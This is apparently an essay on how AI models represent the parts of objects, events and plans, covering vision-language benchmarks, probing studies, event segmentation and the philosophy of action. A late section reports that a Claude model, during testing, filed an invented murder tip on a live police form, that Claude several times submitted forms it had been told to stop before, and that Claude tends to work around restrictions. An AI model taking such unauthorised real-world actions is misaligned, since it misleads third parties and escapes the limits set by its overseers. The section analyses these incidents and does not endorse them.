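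In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) looked for features that signal how two words are related. They covered synonyms, opposites and kinds, but not parts. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing a small number of features reliably changed how a probe classified the relation, but they didn't test whether it also changed the model's output.

### Looking for "part of" inside the model

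Proietti and Lenci looked for parthood directly in Llama 2's input and output word vectors. If the model represented "part of" in one general way, subtracting the vector for "car" from the vector for "wheel" should give roughly the same direction as subtracting "dog" from "tail". They averaged these differences over many pairs to get a "part of" direction, then measured how closely each pair matched it. About 70% to 73% of the pairs from ConceptNet and people's own lists pointed at least slightly in that direction, many of them only weakly.

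Separate directions for vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds worked much better. Vehicle pairs scored an average of 33 on the vehicle direction and about −2 on the mammal direction. Proietti and Lenci conclude that Llama 2 represents parts of vehicles and parts of mammals, but no general relation that covers both.

Even the narrower claim needs care, because the 51 vehicle pairs came from only seven vehicles. If a researcher subtracts "car" from "wheel", "door" and "engine", the three results will be similar partly because the same vector was subtracted from each. Wholes of one type also have similar vectors. Some of the agreement within each group would therefore appear even if the model represented nothing about parthood. The method also ignores the layers in between, and Diera and Scherp found that information about other relations was concentrated in the middle of the network.

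*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a more flexible probe on words in context. The probe computes xᵀWy, like the probes for image patches of the same object, but it has a separate W for each relation and picks the relation with the highest score. Here W needn't be symmetric, so the probe can capture a relation's direction. The training and test words didn't overlap, and the two words in a pair came from different sentences.

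The table shows the probe's scores on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B minus the same probe's scores on random vectors. The last column is the share of pairs for which the probe classified the relation correctly in both orders.

| Relation of the second word to the first | F1 score | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| More general kind | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| More specific kind | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Whole | 0.27 | 0.07 |
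| Part | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The probe detected part-whole pairs about as well as pairs of kinds, but it was much less likely to get the direction right in both orders. Some of this difference may come from the data, which had about ten times as many pairs of meanings for kinds as for parts. Cao and colleagues tested transitivity only for kinds, because they don't regard "part of" as transitive. Llama's score on that test fell as the chain grew longer and dropped below the control's for the most distant pairs. For parts, the study covers only single links, so it doesn't show whether the model represents a hierarchy with the bolt under the guard and the guard under the saw.

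## Where do current models go wrong about the parts of things?

A vision-language model that has learned that saws have guards may report a guard on a saw that has none. Researchers have measured how often models make this kind of error by altering pictures of familiar objects and asking the models about the parts.

### Parts that are not there

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the factory inspector's question directly in *MissingBench-Verified*. They collected photographs of ordinary objects and removed one part that each object needs to work, such as a kettle's spout, a bicycle's handlebar or an aircraft's vertical stabiliser. They used an AI image editor for 64% of the edits and a manual eraser for the rest. The benchmark has 452 pairs of original and edited photographs, with 387 different part names.

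For each image, a model had to say whether the named part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Three people answered the same questions without knowing which images the researchers had edited, and 97.6% of their answers about the edited images were correct. This figure slightly overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers re-edited any item that two of the three got wrong. Still, the task is easy for people, who took about four seconds per image.

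Luo and colleagues queried nine models on 3 and 4 October 2026. The table gives percentages. The columns about a report show results from a further test in which the researchers told the model that a detector had failed to find the part.

| Model | Part present, correct | Part removed, correct | Removed, report before answering | Removed, report after answering | First errors that remained after the report |
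|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 70.1 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 76.3 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 84.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 63.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8 | 46.9 | 52.4 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8 | 46.2 | 56.9 | 61.9 | 70.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5 | 45.1 | 55.5 | 75.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1 | 42.7 | 52.9 | 59.7 | 70.5 |
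| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 57.7 | 73.7 |

On average, the models noticed the missing part about half the time. A model that always answered "clearly visible" would score 100% on the originals, so the models' scores on them are less impressive than they look. When the models were wrong about an edited image, they said "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see". In 73 photographs, all nine models failed to notice that the part was missing. When the researchers repeated the test, individual answers often changed, but no model's overall rate changed by more than four points.

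Luo and colleagues also asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without naming any part in the question. The models still listed the removed part for 20% to 49% of the edited photographs, and their ranking was the same as before. A tendency to say yes when a question mentions a part can't explain those errors.

The nine models don't include the strongest ones publicly available in late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after the test, or the Gemini 4 series. The best models may therefore do better than those in the table.

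### Telling the model that the part is missing

The detector's report was a fixed text that named the part, listed it as not found, and gave a detection confidence of 0.03. The average rate of noticing the missing part rose from 50.6% to 57.7% when the report came before the question, and to 66.1% when it came after the model's first answer. In the second case, between 44% and 85% of a model's first errors still remained, although it had both the photograph and a correct report.

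Something other than timing may explain the difference between the two conditions. In the later condition, the researchers also showed the model its earlier answer and asked it to reconsider, which might have helped by itself. The report was also true every time, because the researchers used it only with edited images. A model that accepted every report would have scored 100% here but failed on a false report about a saw with its guard in place.

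Real detectors would rarely give such a dependable report. Luo and colleagues tested three detectors that search an image for whatever a user names. The best one distinguished original images from edited ones with an AUC of only 0.64, where chance is 0.5. At its usual setting, it reported the named part in 86% of the originals and in 74% of the photographs missing that part.

### Too many legs

Models also overlook extra parts. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of birds with three legs and mammals with five. They also added stripes or curves to well-known logos, and altered flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. They asked models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

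Five leading models of early 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17% across seven kinds of picture, including 6% on logos and 2% on animals. About 94% of their answers about the animals gave the usual number of legs. GPT-5, released later that year, reached 31% overall and 85% on missing or replaced chess pieces, but 5% on animals.

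People make the same mistake when they have almost no time to look. They counted an altered animal's legs correctly 50% of the time when they saw it for a fifth of a second, and 94% of the time when they saw it for two seconds.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them newer, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. The altered images changed many kinds of part, such as a car's wheels or a rabbit's ears. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images (96.9%) but only 47.5% on the altered ones. The averages are much higher than those of 2025, but the tests use different images, so the gap doesn't measure progress exactly.

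On altered images, 77% of the models' errors were the usual number. If the models were just bad at counting, their errors should be spread over many numbers. They also did much worse when a part was removed than when one was added. They gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time after a removal, compared with 22% to 36% after an addition.

The expectation seems to come from recognising the object in the picture. Accuracy barely changed when Alzahrani and colleagues wrote "animal" instead of "parrot" in the question, but it rose by 4.3 points when they blurred everything except the parts to be counted. Vo and colleagues raised average accuracy further, from 17% to 38%, by removing or replacing the background.

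Instructions and longer reasoning help only a little. Warning models that some images might be altered raised accuracy in *CounterCount* by 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason at length before answering raised it by 3.8. In the 2025 tests, telling models to rely only on what was visible added 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answers added 2.7.

Training on the task helps more, but the improvement may not carry over to other subjects. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to count the legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%. The gains on the other altered subjects were smaller and less consistent. The models evidently learned something about legs without learning to check images in general.

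### Naming and outlining parts

In those tests, the question usually names the part. An inspector might instead want a model to say which parts an object has and show where they are. *PARTONOMY* (Blume, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,068 images of 534 kinds of object, including specialised ones such as agricultural aircraft. People had outlined the parts, which had 862 different names.

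A model first chooses the correct list of visible parts from five options. The wrong lists are hard to rule out because the researchers made them by adding, removing or replacing plausible parts. For an agricultural aircraft, the right list might contain wings, a propeller and a spraying rig, while a wrong one leaves out the rig. The model must also outline each part. In other questions, the model identifies which parts the object shares with another kind of object, or identifies the object from its parts.

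The table shows results for the basic question, before and after the researchers trained each model on similar questions about other images. The outline score is the average overlap (intersection over union) with the outlines people drew. Choosing a list at random gives 20%.

| Model | Correct list, before | Correct list, after | Outline overlap, before | Outline overlap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
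| LISA-13B | 21.9 | 30.7 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| PixelLM-13B | 35.0 | 16.5 | 6.8 | 36.8 |
| GLaMM | 48.6 | 30.1 | 5.3 | 36.6 |
| PLUM | 60.2 | 42.1 | 14.5 | 36.2 |

PLUM is the researchers' own model. Unlike the others, it uses its earlier outlines when drawing the next one and needs no special token to start an outline. It did best on both measures before the extra training. That training made every model much better at outlining parts, but three of the four became worse at choosing the right list, so a model that draws better outlines is not necessarily better at identifying which parts are present.

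Outlining parts is hard even for a model that doesn't have to identify them. Two older segmentation models that were given the correct part names reached overlaps of only 11.5% and 13.5%.

All four models also chose the list of parts more accurately after naming the object, and named the object more accurately after choosing the parts. For PLUM, naming the object first raised accuracy on the parts from 58.6% to 70.9%. Knowing which parts an object usually has is useful when the object is complete, but misleading when a part is missing. Blume and colleagues observed that models sometimes list parts they have learned about from text, such as a fish's fin, instead of the parts in the image.

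All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones seem fairly reliable at naming common parts. In the listing test by Luo and colleagues, five models from 2026 listed the part in question for 86% to 90% of the unedited photographs. But that test used ordinary objects, checked for a single essential part and didn't ask for outlines, so it doesn't measure progress on the harder questions in *PARTONOMY*.

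### The right parts in the wrong places

An object can have all its parts and still be assembled wrongly, like a saw with its guard on backwards. To detect this, a model needs to represent how the parts are arranged as well as which ones are present.

In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested convolutional networks on silhouettes of animals. They altered some to disrupt the overall shape while keeping the local details of the outline. The change made the animals harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks, which suggests that the networks relied mostly on these local details. Changes to training and design that were meant to make the networks more like the brain didn't remove this difference from people.

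*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used pairs of images made by arranging the same pieces into two different objects, say a wolf and an elephant. A network that only tallied the pieces would give the same answer for both images, so it would get at most one right. The Configural Shape Score measures how well a network recognises both.

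Across 86 networks, neither accuracy on ImageNet nor a preference for shape over texture fully explained the scores. Networks with higher scores also did better on other tests that depend on shape. Some networks are therefore considerably more sensitive to arrangement than others, and a standard accuracy test wouldn't reveal which.

This is only indirect evidence about parts. The pieces of an anagram are fragments of an image and needn't correspond to a leg or a trunk, so a network could recognise both arrangements without dividing either animal into parts. The paper treats sensitivity to the whole arrangement and composition from parts as separate abilities, and tests only the first. Neither study tested whether a model could report that a part was in the wrong place.

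### Not seeing, not using, or going by what is usual

A model that reports a saw's missing guard as visible may have failed to encode the guard's absence, or may have encoded it but not used that information in its answer. Both failures concern how the model handled the visual evidence. In either case, the wrong answer itself may have come from what saws usually have.

The tests give good evidence that models often answer based on what is usual. Most wrong counts in *CounterCount* were the usual number, and models listed removed parts that no one had mentioned. Determining whether a model saw the visual evidence is much harder because it requires looking inside the model.

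In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models have the evidence for a right answer but don't use it. They asked two seven-billion-parameter models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. Whenever a model was wrong, they used probes to check whether its internal activity contained evidence of both the object and the right answer. The probes found evidence of both in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

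Probes make mistakes too, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors in which the model had the evidence. They added noise to the object in each image and counted how often the probe then found no evidence. They assume that the probe would find nothing at least this often if the evidence were missing. Suppose it finds nothing in 70% of the noisy images and in 16% of the original images that the model got wrong. If the evidence were missing in a fraction m of the errors, the probe should find nothing in at least 0.70m of them. So 0.70m can't exceed 0.16, m is at most 0.23, and the model had the evidence in at least 77% of its errors. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

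Veikherman and colleagues then increased the models' attention to the relevant object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their account, although three quarters of the errors that looked correctable remained.

These results may not apply to missing parts. A model can attend to the red patches in an image of a red traffic light, but a saw's missing guard has no patches to attend to. To represent the guard's absence, the model has to compare the saw in the photograph with how saws usually look.

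Vo and colleagues tested whether a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, contains information about parts that it doesn't use in its answers. Probes distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy on its vision encoder and 89.1% on the last layer of its language model. But the full model was only 49.7% accurate, no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detected.

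The probe may instead have partly detected traces of editing, because the researchers made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of ordinary ones. Their control test used images of four or five plain rectangles, which have no such traces. On these images, the probe on the last layer was right every time and the model was right 65.5% of the time. Four rectangles are no more usual than five, so the model can evidently fail to use evidence even without a misleading expectation.

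Luo and colleagues found the same problem with missing parts. In Qwen3-VL-8B, whose internals they could examine, a linear probe distinguished edited photographs from originals with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.94 from the second layer on. The model's immediate answers reached 0.82. When it reasoned before answering, it detected only 29% of the missing parts. The model seems to have information about the edits that it doesn't use in its answers.

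However, the probe may have detected traces of the editing rather than the absence of the part. It already reached 0.87 after a single layer, which seems early for a network to represent that something is missing. The researchers also trained probes on small regions of the images. A probe on a region far from the missing part did about as well (0.734) as one on the region where the part had been (0.727). An AI editor that redraws a picture can leave traces all over it, which both probes could have detected.

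The researchers also pushed the model's activity in the direction that separates the average edited image from the average original. The model then detected 65.2% of missing parts, up from 27.9%, but it also reported 21.8% of intact parts as missing, up from 2.8%. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of image rose from 62.6% to 71.7%, partly because the model became more likely to report any part as missing.

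A better control would edit both photographs in a pair in the same way, removing the guard from one and something irrelevant from the other. If a probe could still distinguish them, it would be much less likely to be relying on traces of editing.

Some errors instead occur because the model lacks a fact or can't retrieve it. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate these cases with a sequence of questions. They first test whether the model recognises what is in the picture by asking it to accept the right name and reject three wrong ones. If it recognises the subject but gets a factual question about it wrong, they ask again and include the name. A correct answer means that the model knew the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture alone, while another wrong answer suggests that it didn't know the fact. They used these results to train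 probes that predict the likely failure in advance. Choosing a remedy to match the prediction raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points.

Their questions were about people, landmarks, plants and animals, but the same method could test knowledge of parts. A model that doesn't know that a certain saw has a guard needs a parts list, but a list would probably not help with most of the errors in *MissingBench-Verified*, because the objects are familiar and the models already expect the part to be there.

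### Zooming, pointing and other tools

Luo and colleagues sent each model one image at a time, at most 1,600 pixels on its longer side, and gave it no tools. In practice, a model might be able to zoom in on the blade or crop the picture before answering.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a closer view helps. Its altered images show something unusual, such as an unexpected number of wings, and its main prompts are designed to remind the model of the usual answer. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the ordinary images and 46.7% on the altered ones. The researchers then supplied crops, enlargements, or boxes around the relevant region. Crops and enlargements helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but they did little for several open models or made them worse. Because the researchers chose the region, the test doesn't measure whether a model could find it without help.

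A model that can choose when to use tools may not use them. Vo and colleagues let o4-mini crop and enlarge images, but its accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%. It used the tools for 30% of the questions and got about half of those right. It may have used them mostly where they helped, so using them every time would not necessarily raise accuracy to half. On the altered animals, it used them for 40% of the questions and got only 8% of those right.

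Models did much better when they pointed to each item as they counted. Molmo-72B, which has learned to mark items in an image this way, counted the legs of the altered animals correctly 90% of the time when it did so. Moondream, with only two billion parameters, reached 74% by the same method, while far larger models scored close to zero. Having to locate each leg seems to keep a model from giving the usual number.

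It is less clear that pointing would help with missing parts, because a model can't point to a guard that isn't there. It might correctly report that the guard is missing, or it might point to another piece of the housing. The detectors that Luo and colleagues tried also had to locate the named part, and the best of them still reported most missing parts as present.

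## Do models divide actions and plans as people do?

Activities also have parts. Changing the blade of a circular saw includes taking off the old blade, which includes loosening the bolt. These parts have no outline, so we can't find them with rules about creases in a surface. People still divide activities into parts, and psychologists use a simple task to record where they do so. Some researchers have since given language models a similar task.

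### Marking where an event ends

In *Event structure in perception and conception* (2001), Zacks and Tversky define an event as a stretch of time at one place that an observer takes to have a beginning and an end. To record where observers place these boundaries, researchers use a method that Newtson introduced in 1973, in which people watch a film and press a button whenever they think one meaningful unit of activity has ended and another has begun.

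Zacks, Tversky and Iyer used this method in *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events* (2001) to test whether people divide activities into nested parts. Participants watched films of routine activities, such as making a bed, and marked the largest units that seemed natural to them on one viewing and the smallest on another. If the small units are parts of the large ones, every boundary between large units should also be a boundary between small ones, because otherwise a small unit would be split between two large ones.

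People rarely press a button at exactly the same moment twice, so the researchers compared the distance from each coarse boundary to the nearest fine one with the distance expected by chance. Suppose a viewer marks fine boundaries at 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds. A coarse boundary placed at random between them would be 2.5 seconds from the nearest one on average. If the viewer's coarse boundaries come at 21 and 39 seconds, each is only 1 second away.

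The coarse boundaries fell closer to fine ones than they would by chance, and Zacks and colleagues concluded that people spontaneously encode events as hierarchies of parts. The alignment was stronger when participants described each unit as they watched, and slightly stronger for familiar activities. In these descriptions, large units tended to involve different objects, while the small units within a large one tended to be different actions on the same object. For the saw, the large units might be the old blade, the new blade and the guard, and the small units for the old blade might be loosening, lifting and wiping.

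Alignment between coarse and fine boundaries is weaker evidence for a hierarchy than it looks, because detecting amounts of change can be enough to produce it. In *The shape of action* (Hard, Recchia and Tversky, 2011), people went through films as slideshows at their own pace. The picture changed most at the boundaries they marked, and more at coarse boundaries than at fine ones. Suppose the amounts of change at four moments are 9, 3, 8 and 2. A device that marks every change above 5 picks the first and third moments, and one that marks every change above 1 picks all four. Every coarse boundary is then also a fine boundary, although neither device represents parts of anything.

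*Event Segmentation*, a review of this research, concludes that actors' goals, as well as movement, influence where people place boundaries. People mention higher-level goals more often when describing large units, and lower-level goals more often when describing small ones. People also divide events into hierarchies without watching a film. Hard and colleagues point out that people who list what happens at a restaurant name parts such as being seated, looking at the menu and ordering, and then smaller parts of each.

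### Choosing the steps of a plan

Unlike someone dividing up the activity in a film, a planner has to choose the steps before the activity begins. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Correa and colleagues propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the plan much worse.

Planning with subgoals can greatly reduce the amount of searching. Suppose every location in a building has three exits and the destination is eight moves away. A planner who considers every sequence of eight moves has to check 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences. With a subgoal halfway, the planner needs two searches of four moves each, which is only 3⁴ + 3⁴ = 162 sequences. But a badly placed subgoal forces a detour, so the planner has to weigh the amount of searching against the length of the route.

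Correa and colleagues calculated which subgoals were best in 11,117 small networks of locations, then tested 806 people on 30 of these networks. People's choices fitted the researchers' account better than two rival accounts of ideal planning. The best fit was a simpler rule of choosing the location that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other locations. The researchers' account explains why this rule works well.

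Suppose a workshop has two rooms with three benches each. A worker can walk directly between benches in the same room but has to use the doorway to reach the other room. Of the 15 pairs of benches, 9 have one bench in each room. The shortest route for all 9 passes through the doorway, and no shortest route passes through another bench, so the doorway is the natural subgoal.

This gives researchers a reason why one division is better than another, which they lacked for objects. But the networks were much simpler than most jobs. Changing a saw blade, for example, requires tools and some knowledge of saws, and two experienced workers may divide the job differently without either being wrong.

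### Language models and the events in a story

Researchers have mostly given language models the watcher's task, with a written story in place of a film. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an early large language model, stories and a simplified version of the instructions that people receive. They then compared the event boundaries GPT-3 marked with those people marked.

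The measure of agreement matters because most sentences don't end an event. A story of eleven sentences has ten gaps where an event could end. Suppose most people put boundaries after sentences 3 and 7, and a model puts them after sentences 3 and 8. The model agrees with people on eight of the ten gaps, but so would a model that marked no boundaries. The correlation between the first model's marks and people's is only 0.38.

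GPT-3's event boundaries correlated significantly with people's and were, on average, closer to the participants' consensus than an individual participant's were. *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0 on three stories and found that people agreed more with the models than with one another.

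A model can get this result by marking only the boundaries that people share, without dividing stories better than they do. Suppose three people all put boundaries after sentences 3 and 7, and each adds a different third one, after sentence 2, 5 or 9. Any two of them differ on two boundaries. A model that marks only 3 and 7 differs from each person on one boundary and matches the consensus exactly. This model would suit a researcher who wants typical boundaries. Its score would be much less useful to an inspector who wants to know whether it divides a job as one particular worker does, because it misses the boundary that each person adds.

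In the 2025 study, the models had to copy the story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. The prompt specified "large events", so the result covers only the coarse level. Good agreement there doesn't show that a model would also divide small events as people do, or that its small events would fit inside its large ones. Researchers could test for nesting by asking a model for each level in a separate conversation, as Zacks and colleagues used separate viewings. If the model could see its first answer, it could subdivide those events, and the boundaries would align automatically.

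A story is also easier to divide than a film in one respect, because its author has already chosen what to mention and which verbs to use. The sentence "She took off the old blade" presents a minute of filmed movement as one event. When a model and people divide a story in the same way, their agreement may partly reflect the author's division, which they both read.

There is much less evidence comparing how models and people break down plans. Researchers could adapt the experiments of Correa and colleagues by describing the same networks to a model and asking which location it would head for first. Comparing how models and people break down practical jobs would be harder to score. One list might have "remove the guard" where another has "undo the two screws" and "lift off the guard", and the scorer would have to decide whether the lists disagree or differ only in their level of detail. Agreement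 on stories is at best indirect evidence that a model divides its own plans as a person would.

### A step or another description?

A button press records when a viewer thought a unit ended, but not what they thought the unit was. Two people watching the worker at the saw could press at exactly the same moments, and so get a perfect agreement score, even if one thinks the worker is repairing the saw and the other thinks the worker is sabotaging it.

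The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discusses a case of this kind in *Intention* (1957). A man moves the handle of a pump up and down, which pumps water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the man knows it, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe asks whether he is performing four actions (moving his arm, operating the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the household). She answers that he performs one action with four descriptions.

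The four descriptions apply to one action and aren't steps in it, even though each leads to the next. Steps take up separate stretches of time, and after one step the next remains to be done, as with pushing the handle down and lifting it again. Once the man has finished moving the handle, he has nothing further to do in order to poison the household. Winston and colleagues would call pushing the handle down a feature of pumping, as paying is a feature of shopping. Poisoning the household isn't related to pumping in that way.

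Now suppose somebody writes down the man's steps as accurately as possible:

1. Grip the handle.
2. Push it down.
3. Lift it.
4. Repeat until the tank is full.

The list is accurate and includes every movement, but it doesn't show that he is poisoning anyone. Adding detail, such as dividing step 2 into movements of the shoulder, elbow and wrist, wouldn't help, because the list would still fit a man who pumps clean water into the same tank. The two men differ in what water they pump and who drinks it, which a list of movements doesn't include.

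The same thing can happen in the factory. A worker's job sheet might correctly read "measure the board, mark it, cut it". But if the saw's guard was off, cutting the board was also operating an unguarded saw. The sheet has no separate entry for this because it wasn't a separate step.

### One act or several?

Philosophers disagree about how many acts there are in such cases. Donald Davidson defended Anscombe's answer. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he describes someone who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler, and he counts this as one act with four descriptions.

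He later supported this with an account of the logic of action sentences, in which they refer to events. "The man pumped at noon" becomes

∃e (Pumping(e, man) ∧ AtNoon(e)),

which means that there was an event e that was a pumping by the man and took place at noon. This explains why it follows that the man pumped, since one can drop the second condition and keep the first. Once events can satisfy several conditions, nothing prevents the event that was a pumping from being a poisoning as well.

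Alvin Goldman argued for the opposite view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). He held that an act is a person having a property at a time, and that two acts are the same only if the person, the property and the time are all the same. Moving a handle and poisoning a household are different properties, so the man performs at least two acts at once, and Goldman says that the first generates the second. One of his arguments is that if they were the same act, they should have the same effects. The man's moving the handle caused water to rise in the pipe, but it seems wrong to say that his poisoning the household caused the water to rise.

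Davidson's one-act view also has an awkward implication about timing. If the household falls ill a week later, the man had finished poisoning them before anyone was ill. A defender can reply that a description may become true of an event after it is over, just as a president's birth happens long before anyone can call it the birth of a president. A drawback of Goldman's view is that it implies a very large number of acts. Moving the handle, moving it slowly and moving it with the left hand are three different properties, so a man who pumps slowly with his left hand performs three different acts and many more.

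Goldman's acts can also be drawn as a tree, and generation resembles proper parthood. If moving the handle generates the pumping and the pumping generates the poisoning, then moving the handle generates the poisoning, and none of these relations holds in reverse. But generation doesn't satisfy weak supplementation, the principle that a whole with one proper part must have another part that doesn't overlap the first. If moving the handle were a proper part of what the man did, he would have had to do something else as well, but all he did was move the handle.

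Judith Jarvis Thomson took a third position in *Acts and Other Events* (1977), on which an act such as a killing includes some of its effects. Moving the handle is then one proper part of the poisoning, and the household's falling ill is another. This satisfies supplementation, but the second part isn't something the man does with his hands. So on all three views, a complete list of his movements leaves out the poisoning, though the views differ over whether the list omits a description, a further act or the rest of a larger act.

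### A false tip to the police

An incident in 2026 had the same structure. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form and submitted it.

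According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the writer of the message claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, which contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields blank. The police said the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, and that they knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

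Neither Anthropic nor these press reports describe the case in Anscombe's terms, so the comparison with the pump is this section's interpretation. On Davidson's view, "submitting a form" and "filing a false murder tip" describe the same act. The table shows how the description changes as it includes more of the circumstances.

| Description of the act | What makes the description true |
|---|---|
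| Pressing a button | The model sent that command to the browser |
| Submitting a form | The button sent off what the model had typed |
| Giving the police a murder tip | The form belonged to a police site, and the page concerned a real homicide |
| Filing a false murder tip | The model had invented the sighting |

A log of the run could accurately list "open the page", "fill in the text field" and "press submit". Filing a false tip wouldn't appear as a fourth step, because the model had nothing left to do after pressing the button. A reader could infer it from the typed text and the site's address, but only if they also knew that the model had witnessed nothing.

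The published accounts match different rows of the table. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) uses the category "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The Straits Times headline, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), is close to the last row. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would know that something had gone wrong and have little idea of what it might mean to a victim's family.

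The test's instructions also mixed levels of description. They barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or making destructive submissions. Logging in is fairly easy to recognise from what happens in the browser, but whether a submission is destructive depends on who receives it and what they may do with it. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". That is true if the act is described only as submitting a form, but if the description includes the recipient and what they may do with the submission, the act arguably broke the rule against destructive submissions.

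Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". This is another description of the same act, and it may best fit what the model was trying to do. Anscombe held that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another, as when a man working a pump also makes a clicking noise without noticing. But the public record doesn't establish how the model represented its act. It might have represented the act only as completing an example, or it might also have represented it as misleading the police and gone ahead, and the form would have received the same text in either case.

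The case is poor evidence that models divide actions differently from people, because a human tester who types dummy text into a live form can make a similar mistake. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This case fits that explanation only loosely, because there was no explicit restriction on forms to work around.

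In a related test, Claude did misjudge where the last step began. Novaknown reports that Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but that Claude several times submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. An accurate list of the form's pages would have corrected this mistake. A similar list for the Philadelphia site would have shown a text field and a submit button, and the model used both correctly.

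## Are there reasons to expect a model to divide the world as people do?

Researchers have barely compared how people and models break down plans, so anyone who expects the two to agree must rely partly on more general arguments. One is that the world makes some divisions more useful than others to any learner. Another is that models seem to become more alike as they become more capable. But some researchers argue that a capable model might use concepts that don't match human ones at all.

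### Summaries that suit any learner

Knowing whether a circular saw's blade is spinning helps predict what the saw will do next. The positions of the blade's atoms don't help, because the effects of single atoms die out long before they reach anyone across the room. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, developed this idea into the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some summaries of a system are so useful that a wide range of learners will come to use them. If blades and guards are among those summaries, there is reason to expect a model to represent them even if nobody labels them.

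Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. A handful isn't enough to rule out everything the word might mean, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they heard it. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but people also have similar brains and bodies, which a model doesn't have.

Wentworth and Lorell also give exact conditions under which one learner's concept must be available to another. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that a learner observes, and let Λ be a latent variable, meaning something the learner uses to explain them without observing it directly. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

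- Mediation, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For a learner who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, so either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of orange and blue saws, and each saw's guard is the same colour as its housing. Each piece has a 50% chance of being scratched, independently of the other. X₁ is the guard's colour and whether it is scratched, and X₂ is the same for the housing. The saw's colour meets the redundancy condition because it can be determined from either piece alone.

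It also meets the mediation condition. An orange, scratched guard has a probability of 1/4, and so does an orange, unscratched housing. If the pieces were independent, a saw would have both with a probability of 1/16, but the actual probability is 1/8. Among orange saws, each has a probability of 1/2 and both occur together with a probability of 1/4, which is the product of the two, so the colour accounts for the whole connection between the pieces.

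Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the guard and the housing but use different internal variables. Alice uses the saw's colour, while Bob can use any variable that satisfies mediation. By the theorem, Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

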